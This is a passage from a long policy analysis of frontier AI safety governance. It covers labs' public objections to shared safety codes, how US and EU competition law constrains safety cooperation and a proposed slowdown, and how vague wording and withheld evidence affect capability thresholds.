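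Cohere also had commercial reasons to object. It sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and governments, and part of its appeal is that it isn't one of the big American labs. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gomez had warned in June 2026 that relying on rented foreign AI was dangerous for a country. Canada's government later announced an investment of $1.6 billion in the company. Cohere could gain if customers come to distrust the American labs. If those labs write a standard that suits their own products, Cohere may have to pay more to meet it, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. These interests give Gomez a motive to object, but they don't make his argument wrong.

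A competitor could have learned something about Cohere's strategy from the post, but hardly anything about its models. Cohere has accepted standards when governments or independent experts ran the process. It made the Seoul commitments in 2024, signed the EU code, and signed the Paris call two months after the post.

### Zuckerberg, Huang and the draft executive order

The opposition of Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang may have had the largest effect of any objection described here, but the evidence for it is the weakest. It comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, whose report of 24 September 2026 李 summarises in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They said that the White House had considered a public-private body to regulate AI and had drafted an executive order, but that the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told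 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

If this account is right, the two men stopped a plan that gave the government a role, and three labs, not including Meta or Nvidia, took over the standards work. But the account may overstate the men's influence, because 李 also mentions that Congress was moving slowly before the November elections and that the White House wasn't pushing for new AI rules.

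Neither executive seems to have published a statement about the draft order, so their reasons have to be inferred from their more general comments on AI oversight and risk. Huang told a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", and he called such predictions irresponsible. He was disputing that danger, and could still accept an oversight body for more ordinary risks. Nvidia also sells the chips on which labs train their models, so a slowdown could cost it sales.

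Zuckerberg set out his position in an essay called *The Future Is for Everyone*. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared it with policy statements from four other companies. The main differences concern what should happen before a company releases a powerful model:

| Company | Position on checks before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new government agency should test frontier models and be able to block a dangerous release |
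| Microsoft (in 2023) | A new regulator should license models before deployment |
| Google | Developers should certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision |
| OpenAI | A government centre should test models; no position on whether it could stop a release |
| Meta | No review before release; developers should give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training |

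Zuckerberg's stated reason is that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. A rival might conclude that Meta considers the race very close, though a company that wants to avoid regulation would probably say this whether or not it believed it.

Zuckerberg seems to object to delay rather than disclosure, since his alternative is to offer officials an unfinished model. That would show them the model's abilities earlier than a review of the finished one, so a lab that mainly feared disclosure would be unlikely to offer it. Officials can also keep what they learn secret from Meta's competitors, which Meta couldn't expect of a body run by rival labs.

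Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in the essay. Yet five days after The Information's report, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord, which calls for an external auditor at each company. Perhaps they had always been willing to accept outside checks that couldn't be used to delay a release. The accord may also have been easier to sign because it has no legal force.

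### Who stayed out of the Paris call

Google and Meta were not among the ten companies that signed the Paris call on 9 November 2026. BetaKit pointed out that the American and Chinese governments were also absent. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that four nonprofits also signed, including LawZero and SaferAI.

News coverage of the call gives no reason for either company's absence. It isn't clear that they refused, since the call remains open to new signatories and they may still be considering the text.

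Google and Meta knew about the process behind the call. The Paris meeting continued talks that began over lunch at the G7 summit on 17 June, where Demis Hassabis represented Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang represented Meta. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) named ten AI companies whose leaders were at the summit meeting. All of them except Google and Meta later signed the call.

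The American government's attitude doesn't explain the difference. According to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, the government declined to join a French plan for a G7 group on testing advanced AI, partly because it feared unnecessary bureaucracy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris call even though they are American too.

The contents of the call also don't make it much clearer why a company wouldn't sign. Besides the planned evaluation framework, the call covers early warnings of serious incidents, stronger internal oversight at the labs, confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale damage, ABC Color reported. A company could object to any of these, or it might just think that a non-binding declaration isn't worth signing. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, told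 Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

Google and Meta gave no reasons for abstaining, so competitors could learn almost nothing from their decisions, and nobody could respond or change the text to bring them in. Both companies had made the Seoul commitments and signed the White House accord, so neither objects to every joint promise.

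### Sorting the reasons

Five public statements in these cases criticise a shared standard, or a plan for one, and give reasons: Meta's, xAI's and Google's on the EU code, Cohere's post and Zuckerberg's essay. Together they give 12 main reasons. The most common complaint is that rules would slow development. It needs its own category, in addition to the six that might be expected in advance, which are legal uncertainty, scope, trade secrets, openness, competition and technical validity.

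| Type of reason | Who gave it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Meta (the code would throttle development); xAI (harm to innovation); Google (slower approvals); Zuckerberg (a month's delay) | 4 |
| Scope | Meta (measures beyond the AI Act); xAI (copyright rules go too far); Google (departures from EU copyright law) | 3 |
| Competition | Cohere (dominant labs would write the rules; they want looser competition law) | 2 |
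| Legal uncertainty | Meta | 1 |
| Trade secrets | Google | 1 |
| Technical validity | Cohere (standards should rest on scientific evidence) | 1 |
| Openness | Nobody | 0 |

None of the 12 reasons concerns a specific capability threshold. No company said that a particular test was unreliable or that a particular threshold was too low or too high.

Someone else might sort these objections a little differently. Zuckerberg's fear of losing the American lead could count as competition, and the long statements by Cohere and Zuckerberg may contain smaller reasons that the table omits. The table also leaves out Huang's remark because he was talking about predictions of disaster. Including it would add one to the count for technical validity.

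Surprisingly, the companies didn't give openness as a main reason for rejecting any of the standards discussed here. Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a rule that assumes the developer can control how its model is used is difficult to apply to them. The companies were certainly thinking about openness by July 2026, when Huang published a letter in favour of open-weight models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Cohere and most of the biggest developers signed the letter, but Anthropic didn't.

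### Why nobody mentioned a threshold

The result fits the theory that labs avoid discussing thresholds in public because competitors are listening, but it fits other explanations equally well.

The simplest explanation for why labs haven't publicly objected to a common threshold is that nobody has proposed one. Neither the EU code nor the Paris call contains one, and the body that Gomez attacked hadn't written any standards. A draft that set one threshold for all labs and invited public comments would better test whether they object.

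The sample also leaves out objections that labs keep private, so it may understate their disagreement on some topics. Suppose, for illustration, that labs have 40 objections to various drafts, 20 about thresholds and 20 about other matters, and that they publish only one of the objections about thresholds and ten of the others. The public would see the same totals if labs had only two objections about thresholds and 20 about other matters, and published half of each.

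Five statements are also a very small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and 30 percent of all such statements mentioned a threshold, there would be a 17 percent chance that none of the five did. The sample isn't random either, because refusals and accusations make the news, while technical comments on a draft usually don't. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's question to NIST about marginal risk bears directly on thresholds but attracted far less attention than Meta's LinkedIn post.

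The cases show that companies can object in public without revealing much about their models. Their statements were general, and a rival would have learned more from an ordinary product announcement. This is somewhat reassuring for a lab that wants to complain about copyright or who writes the rules. A lab that wants to show that a biology test gives wrong results would need to publish details, and none of these companies tried that.

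These public objections make labs look less keen on strict rules than they are, not keener. Meta, xAI, Google and Zuckerberg all objected that rules would require too much or take too long, while Cohere objected to the rules' authors. But the examples are all of companies refusing or criticising standards, so they were always likely to include more complaints about strictness. A wider sample would include Anthropic's call for an agency that could block releases, which is a public complaint that existing rules are too weak.

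## How competition law limits what labs can discuss

Labs that negotiate a shared standard are also competitors, and competition law (called antitrust law in the US) restricts what competitors may agree on and tell each other. When safety staff find a problem with a draft, their lab's lawyers may therefore want to review what the lab says about it, and the lawyers' concerns differ from those of the safety staff.

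Talks about safety can break competition law in several ways. If labs agree to release models later or to develop fewer of them, customers get less than competition would have given them. If labs tell each other about unreleased products, they can coordinate without an explicit agreement. If the largest labs write a standard that smaller rivals can't meet, they can use it to keep those rivals out of the market.

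### The American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, regardless of the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are a standard example.

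Suppose two labs agree to release only one model a year. If a court applies the per se rule, a plaintiff wouldn't have to show that the agreement harmed competition. If the labs instead agree on a test for biological risk, the plaintiff would normally have to show that the test harmed competition, and the labs could defend the test by pointing to its benefits.

Labs will struggle to defend an agreement under US antitrust law by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs can still argue that a common safety test gives customers a better product.

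Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the labs. But an antitrust expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

### Standards bodies

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards bodies, because common standards can help customers and make products safer. But companies can abuse the standard-setting process. In Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote it and vote against plastic. They said plastic conduit was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court refused to shield their campaign from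 antitrust liability as if it were ordinary lobbying of a government.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must apply the rule of reason when they judge how these bodies develop standards. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work, anyone who wins an antitrust suit over that work can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times their losses.

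The Act protects a standards organization but not the companies that take part in it, so a lab could still face triple damages for what it did at a meeting. The Act also covers only organizations whose procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. An organization run by three labs, with no outside members and no way to appeal, would have trouble qualifying.

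A related law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects companies in a joint research venture. Labs could use it to develop a test together, but the act excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that the act offers only partial protection.

### The European approach

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is harmful by its nature, so the authorities don't have to prove its effects. This rule resembles the American per se rule, except that companies can in principle still justify the agreement by showing that it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves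 enough competition in place.

The European Commission's guidelines on horizontal agreements (those between competitors), revised in 2023, explain how it applies competition law. Under the guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can use it on fair terms. The EU code of practice meets most of these conditions, although independent experts, not the labs, wrote it.

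The guidelines are stricter about sensitive information, which can include the features of future products. Competitors don't need a formal agreement to break the law. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official made this point about pricing software in March 2026. European law also presumes that a lab that hears a rival's release plans will use the information unless it clearly objects or reports the matter.

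In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The companies could have made their cars cleaner than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this. The Commission did not object to their work on a standard filler neck or on quality standards for the fluid. So the companies could legally agree on common technical standards, but not on how much to improve their products.

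### Four things labs might agree to do

No court has yet decided how these rules apply to safety cooperation between AI labs. Judging by the rules and cases above, labs take the least legal risk when they agree on a common test and the most when they agree to a slowdown.

| Act | Likely American treatment | Likely European treatment | What adds risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a common test | Rule of reason | Normally lawful if the process is open and the test voluntary | The test favours its authors' models, or rivals can't use it |
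| Agreeing on a threshold | Rule of reason if each lab decides how to respond | Similar to a test if voluntary | Labs promise to hold back models that cross it |
| Sharing unreleased capability results | Usually rule of reason, but a court may treat it as evidence of a hidden agreement | Possibly a restriction by object | Named models, scores and release dates |
| Agreeing to slow down | High risk of per se illegality | Probably a restriction by object | Fixed limits, mutual checks and penalties |

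A shared safety test leaves every lab free to build and release what it likes. In Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), a columnist reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety testing lawful. The main danger is excluding smaller developers, who have good reason to sue if customers won't buy a model that hasn't passed the test and only the labs that wrote the test can run it.

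Agreeing on a threshold is legally riskier because it may affect which models reach the market. Suppose labs agree that a score above 60 on a biology test indicates serious risk, and each then decides for itself what to do. That agreement is close to an ordinary technical standard. If they also promise not to release any model that scores above 60, they have agreed to limit output, at least until they find adequate safeguards. A promise to add a filter would fall between these two cases, since customers would still get the model.

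aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, points out that a company that helps set a threshold also influences whether a rival's model clears it. This is a fair concern, though the post is wrong to describe the labs' current thresholds as common.

Whether labs can share unreleased test results depends on what the results contain. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about threats. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards resembles that information. But a report that a lab's next model scored 71 and will launch in March is closer to a product plan, even if the lab sends it for safety reasons.

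An agreement to slow down carries the most legal risk because it limits output directly. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but a court might find a formal agreement between the labs illegal per se. Separate contracts between each lab and the same independent auditor would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

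For a pause to work, labs need to notify each other, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who hasn't. Written rules for doing this would make the pause easier to attack in court, because they would give a plaintiff strong evidence of an agreement.

### The request for a waiver

The second step of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the government didn't have to join the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

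A waiver for conversations wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement to limit the pace of progress, which needs a waiver most. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

By contrast, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* noted that the three companies' talks seemed to be about safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow down. So OpenAI and Amodei may have disagreed less about the law than about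 what they wanted to do.

As a compromise, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption from competition law for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September, Asianet Newsable relayed a report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would help labs share warnings and perhaps some test results, but it wouldn't let them agree to slow AI development.

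### What the authorities have said

American officials have mostly told the labs that they don't need an exemption. On the day Lehane spoke, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep out challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming, suggesting that existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and saying that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq.

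Woodward's department was also considering new guidance. The labs have had little to guide them since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. aicentral reports that the two agencies began a joint inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had issued none by July. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, as saying the division discussed collaboration between AI companies "every single day".

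New guidance would show the labs when the agencies intended to sue, and a court might find it persuasive. But it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the FTC's separate investigation of several AI companies as covering unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. It doesn't describe an inquiry into whether the labs agreed to slow down.

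### The lawsuit over pacing

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (listed as xAI in the White House accord). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

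The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies that day as acceptance. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global slowdown.

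This evidence looks weak. Executives can agree that an industry should slow down without promising each other that they will. Altman's reply committed OpenAI to accepting independent evaluators, not to slowing down. The July statement was partly a request to governments, and the law generally protects such requests. The plaintiffs don't object to them either, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them.

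But the labs had also talked privately. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing such a body before the essay appeared. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, the plaintiffs will probably ask for records of those talks. An engineer's message about when a rival should release a model could then matter more than anything the executives posted.

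The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks is therefore legal on their account, if the company made it independently.

The case was still in its early stages in November. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused the separation. That ruling didn't settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

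### Whether the White House accord protects the labs

Eleven days after the lawsuit, all four defendants signed the White House accord, which includes a clause on regular meetings. The accord gives the companies no immunity, so the president can ask them to meet while their customers sue them for cooperating. The Legal 500 column calls this a paradox.

In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials knew about the scheme and had approved of it. The Supreme Court held that informal approval didn't protect them, because Congress had set out a formal way to get immunity and they hadn't used it. Companies that want protection need a statute that grants it. The Defense Production Act, for instance, gives companies a defence for following certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved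 and supervised.

The accord may still help the labs a little. They can cite it as evidence that they met for safety reasons, and the Justice Department would find it awkward to sue them merely for holding meetings that the president had encouraged. But the clause mentions only standards and best practices, so it gives them no reason to discuss release dates or a common pace. Private plaintiffs could also use the regular meetings as evidence that the companies had opportunities to make a deal.

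### What lawyers may take out of an objection

The most useful objections contain the details that worry lawyers most. In a hypothetical example, a lab's safety staff want to send this comment to the other members of a standards group:

> Our next model, due in March, scored 71 on the proposed biology test, where the threshold is 60. But only 2 of 40 novices who used it completed the laboratory task.

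The lab's lawyers might change it to:

> The proposed threshold may not reflect real-world risk, and we would welcome further study.

The revised comment protects the lab but gives the drafters almost no useful information. They no longer know that the test and the laboratory trial gave different results, or how large the difference was. They could easily conclude that the lab just wants a looser rule.

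The lawyers could have cut only the release date and the reference to the next model from the lab's comment, and kept the finding that a model scoring above the threshold gave novices little practical help. But competitors might still guess which model the lab meant, and a cautious lawyer has little reason to take that risk. The lab could face years of litigation, while everyone would share the benefit of a better threshold.

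The lab's legal risk also depends on where it objects. American law generally protects companies that petition the government, even if they do it together. A lab that gives its results to NIST is therefore usually safer than one that gives them to competitors at a private standards body. If several labs write a joint letter to NIST, though, this protection may not cover what they tell each other about their release plans while drafting it.

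There doesn't seem to be a public example of lawyers weakening an objection to an AI standard in this way. The vague wording of the Frontier Model Forum's letter on AI 800-1 is consistent with it, but the Forum's members may not have agreed on anything more specific. A lab also has commercial reasons to remove the same details, so it can cite antitrust law for leaving out what it wanted to withhold anyway.

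### A real obstacle or an excuse?

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty discourages labs from cooperating even when they would probably win in court. A lab's top lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy. The lawsuit supports his argument, since the plaintiffs needed little more than public statements to bring it, and even a weak case costs money to defend.

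Others think the labs are exaggerating. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that labs don't have to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already allows legitimate safety cooperation. Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest labs, as PYMNTS reported in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

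Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's discussion opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks labs have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests.

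The critics are right that labs don't need an antitrust waiver to agree on common tests and voluntary thresholds. Labs have exchanged safety information through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025, and three of them are planning a standards body without waiting for a waiver. Kanter argues that each lab can make its own products safe, but this doesn't resolve Amodei's concern that a lab that slows down alone will fall behind less careful rivals. Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, and agency guidance wouldn't fully remove it.

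It is harder to judge whether labs can lawfully share evidence about unreleased models, but a lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. None of the labs seems to have announced such a request for sharing test results. If the department refused to approve even a narrow exchange, the lab that asked would have a much stronger case that the law prevents it from sharing.

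## How participation and silence affect the quality of standards

If a lab's lawyers cut the test scores from its comment, or if the lab never comments at all, the drafters still have to put the threshold somewhere. To judge whether the labs' involvement made the result better or worse, it helps to have some idea of what a good threshold looks like. It should meet five conditions:

1. It tracks real risk, so models above it need the safeguards and models below it don't.
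2. Two competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same model.
3. Outsiders can compare the results of different labs.
4. It takes effect before any model reaches it.
5. Its owners can revise it when the evidence changes.

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. Two testers would score a quick multiple-choice test the same way, but the result would be weak evidence about real danger, while a laboratory trial may finish too late, as Anthropic found. If a threshold's owners can easily revise it, they can also easily weaken it.

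Labs can damage a threshold by agreeing on wording loose enough to fit all their existing policies, withholding evidence, arguing until the threshold comes too late, or moving to a friendlier standards body.

### Wording that fits every policy

Suppose three labs each require safeguards once a model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory task by a set amount. The threshold is 10 percentage points at the first lab, 20 at the second and 40 at the third. All three could sign a text that requires safeguards for a "significant" rise without changing their policies. A model that raises the share by 25 points would still need safeguards at the first two labs but not at the third.

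The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members that the main danger is a model that significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use biological weapons. All the members' thresholds qualify the help with a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledged that developers therefore have to use their own judgment, which makes their results harder to compare, and suggested that they agree on a definition.

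That was in May 2025. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* described the same problem in almost the same words and made the same suggestion.

The labs also differ on what to compare a model with. These were the members' positions on biological risk in mid-2025:

| Lab | What it compared the model with | Whom the model would be helping |
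|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Research and tools that are publicly available now | A non-expert, who must be able to succeed reliably |
| Anthropic | Online resources of 2023 | Someone with a basic science background, funding and up to a year |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated in the threshold | An actor with few resources |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Small groups with low or moderate skill |
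| Microsoft | Current tools, including open-weight models | A science graduate (known weapons) or an expert (new ones) |
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |

The choice of baseline can determine whether a lab has to act. For example, 5 of 100 novices might complete a task with 2021 tools, 20 with everything available today, and 25 with a new model. The model would then add 20 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only 5 over today's. If two labs both read "significant" as 10 percentage points, only the lab using the 2021 baseline would have to act.

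A moving baseline also allows what Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep". If each new model raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points, the rate could rise from 20 to 60 percent over eight releases without any single model adding a significant amount. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise warns that comparing models with earlier AI systems can gradually make an intolerable risk look normal.

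A fixed baseline avoids this, but the Forum points out that it becomes outdated. Some dangerous knowledge spreads for reasons unrelated to AI, and a lab still using a 2021 baseline would attribute all of that spread to its model. The lab might also have to hold back a model while less careful rivals sell similar ones.

### Is the consensus on cyberattacks real?

In its cyber report, the Frontier Model Forum again found agreement on two dangers: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. But the six members' thresholds listed in the report fit this description poorly. Only Amazon's and Microsoft's mention the attacker's skill, and Amazon's describes a "moderately skilled" attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking.

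The list also includes a threshold that Anthropic hadn't set. The Forum quoted Anthropic's description of a dangerous cyber capability, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the next sentence, in which Anthropic said that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". The paper reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from later that February, dropped the category, although Anthropic still runs cyber tests.

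OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, according to Anterola and colleagues. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm is expected. A model that can automate attacks could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for instance if defenders could block most of the attacks. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", has no equivalent at the other two labs.

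Even if the labs used identical wording, their results might not be comparable. Before a cyber test, a lab gives its model hacking tools and instructions, and better ones produce a higher score. The Forum notes that developers have no standard way to provide them.

### Could the labs have been more precise?

The vague wording may reflect the state of the science as much as the labs' reluctance to change their policies. Anterola and colleagues tried to do better by translating each company's thresholds into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

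expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $10 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises to $18 million, so the model adds $8 million. The researchers then adjust for how the lab releases the model. If restricting it to vetted customers halves the added harm, the model adds $4 million. A model that anyone can download might add more than $8 million, because users can remove its safeguards.

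The method would let a regulator compare two labs' thresholds in dollars, but the inputs are very uncertain. The paper uses one estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A model that made cybercrime 1 percent worse would add $5 billion in losses based on the first figure and $166 million based on the second. The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

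So even a braver committee couldn't simply have replaced "significant" with a figure that everyone could defend. But it could have picked a baseline year, which requires a decision more than new evidence. The labs' failure to pick one is better evidence than their use of "significant" that none of them wanted to change its position.

The law may add to this reluctance. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety framework. The state can enforce a commitment like "we will pause if novices' success rises by 10 points" much more easily than one like "we may consider pausing."

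### What converged between 2024 and 2025

METR's successive comparisons show how similar the frameworks have become. In August 2024 METR could compare only three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 it had twelve, and in December 2025 it looked at the same twelve companies again.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Nothing |
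| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA added |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | Nothing |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 | xAI and NVIDIA added |

The big change came before March 2025, when nine more companies published frameworks, most with the same main elements as the first three. Progress was slow after that. METR counts only whether a framework contains an element, so it treats a precise threshold and a vague one the same. Some of the later changes may reflect how METR read a document rather than a new promise.

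Two of the leading labs moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In the March edition, OpenAI's framework covered models that could manipulate people at scale, while Google DeepMind's didn't. By December, OpenAI had removed the category and Google DeepMind had added one for harmful manipulation.

xAI is the clearest case of a lab becoming less precise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. In July xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4. It may have decided that they measured the wrong thing.

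### When the best evidence is missing

A precise threshold can still be in the wrong place. Suppose five labs advise a committee on where to set a threshold on a ten-point danger scale. Their honest private estimates are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, which average 4.8.

The two lowest estimates, 2 and 3, come from the labs with the strongest unreleased models. Only these labs have seen models with scores that low give real help with a weapon. To explain this, they would have to reveal what their next models can do, so they stay silent. The committee hears only the other three estimates, 5, 6 and 8, and sets the threshold at their average, 6.3. A model that scores 5.5 can then go on sale without the extra safeguards. It would have needed them if all five labs had spoken, because the average would have been 4.8.

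| Who stays silent | Average the committee hears |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.8 |
| The lab at 3 | 5.3 |
| The lab at 2 | 5.5 |
| The labs at 2 and 3 | 6.3 |
| The labs at 6 and 8 | 3.3 |

Asking more labs doesn't help if they know as little as the three that spoke. Five more estimates that also average 6.3 would make the committee more confident without reducing its error. Using the median, the middle estimate, instead of the average helps a little. The median would be 5 if all five labs spoke and 6 if the two with the lowest estimates stayed silent, so their silence raises it by 1 point, compared with 1.5 for the average.

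The simple average may also understate the damage. If the two silent labs know more than the others, a careful committee would give their estimates extra weight. Counting those two estimates twice would put the threshold at about 4.1, even further from 6.3.

Missing evidence can also make a threshold too strict, as the last row of the table shows. The labs with the strongest models may have found that high scores don't translate into practical help, like the hypothetical lab whose model scored 71 on a biology test but was of little use to novices. If those labs don't share this finding, the committee will restrict harmless models.

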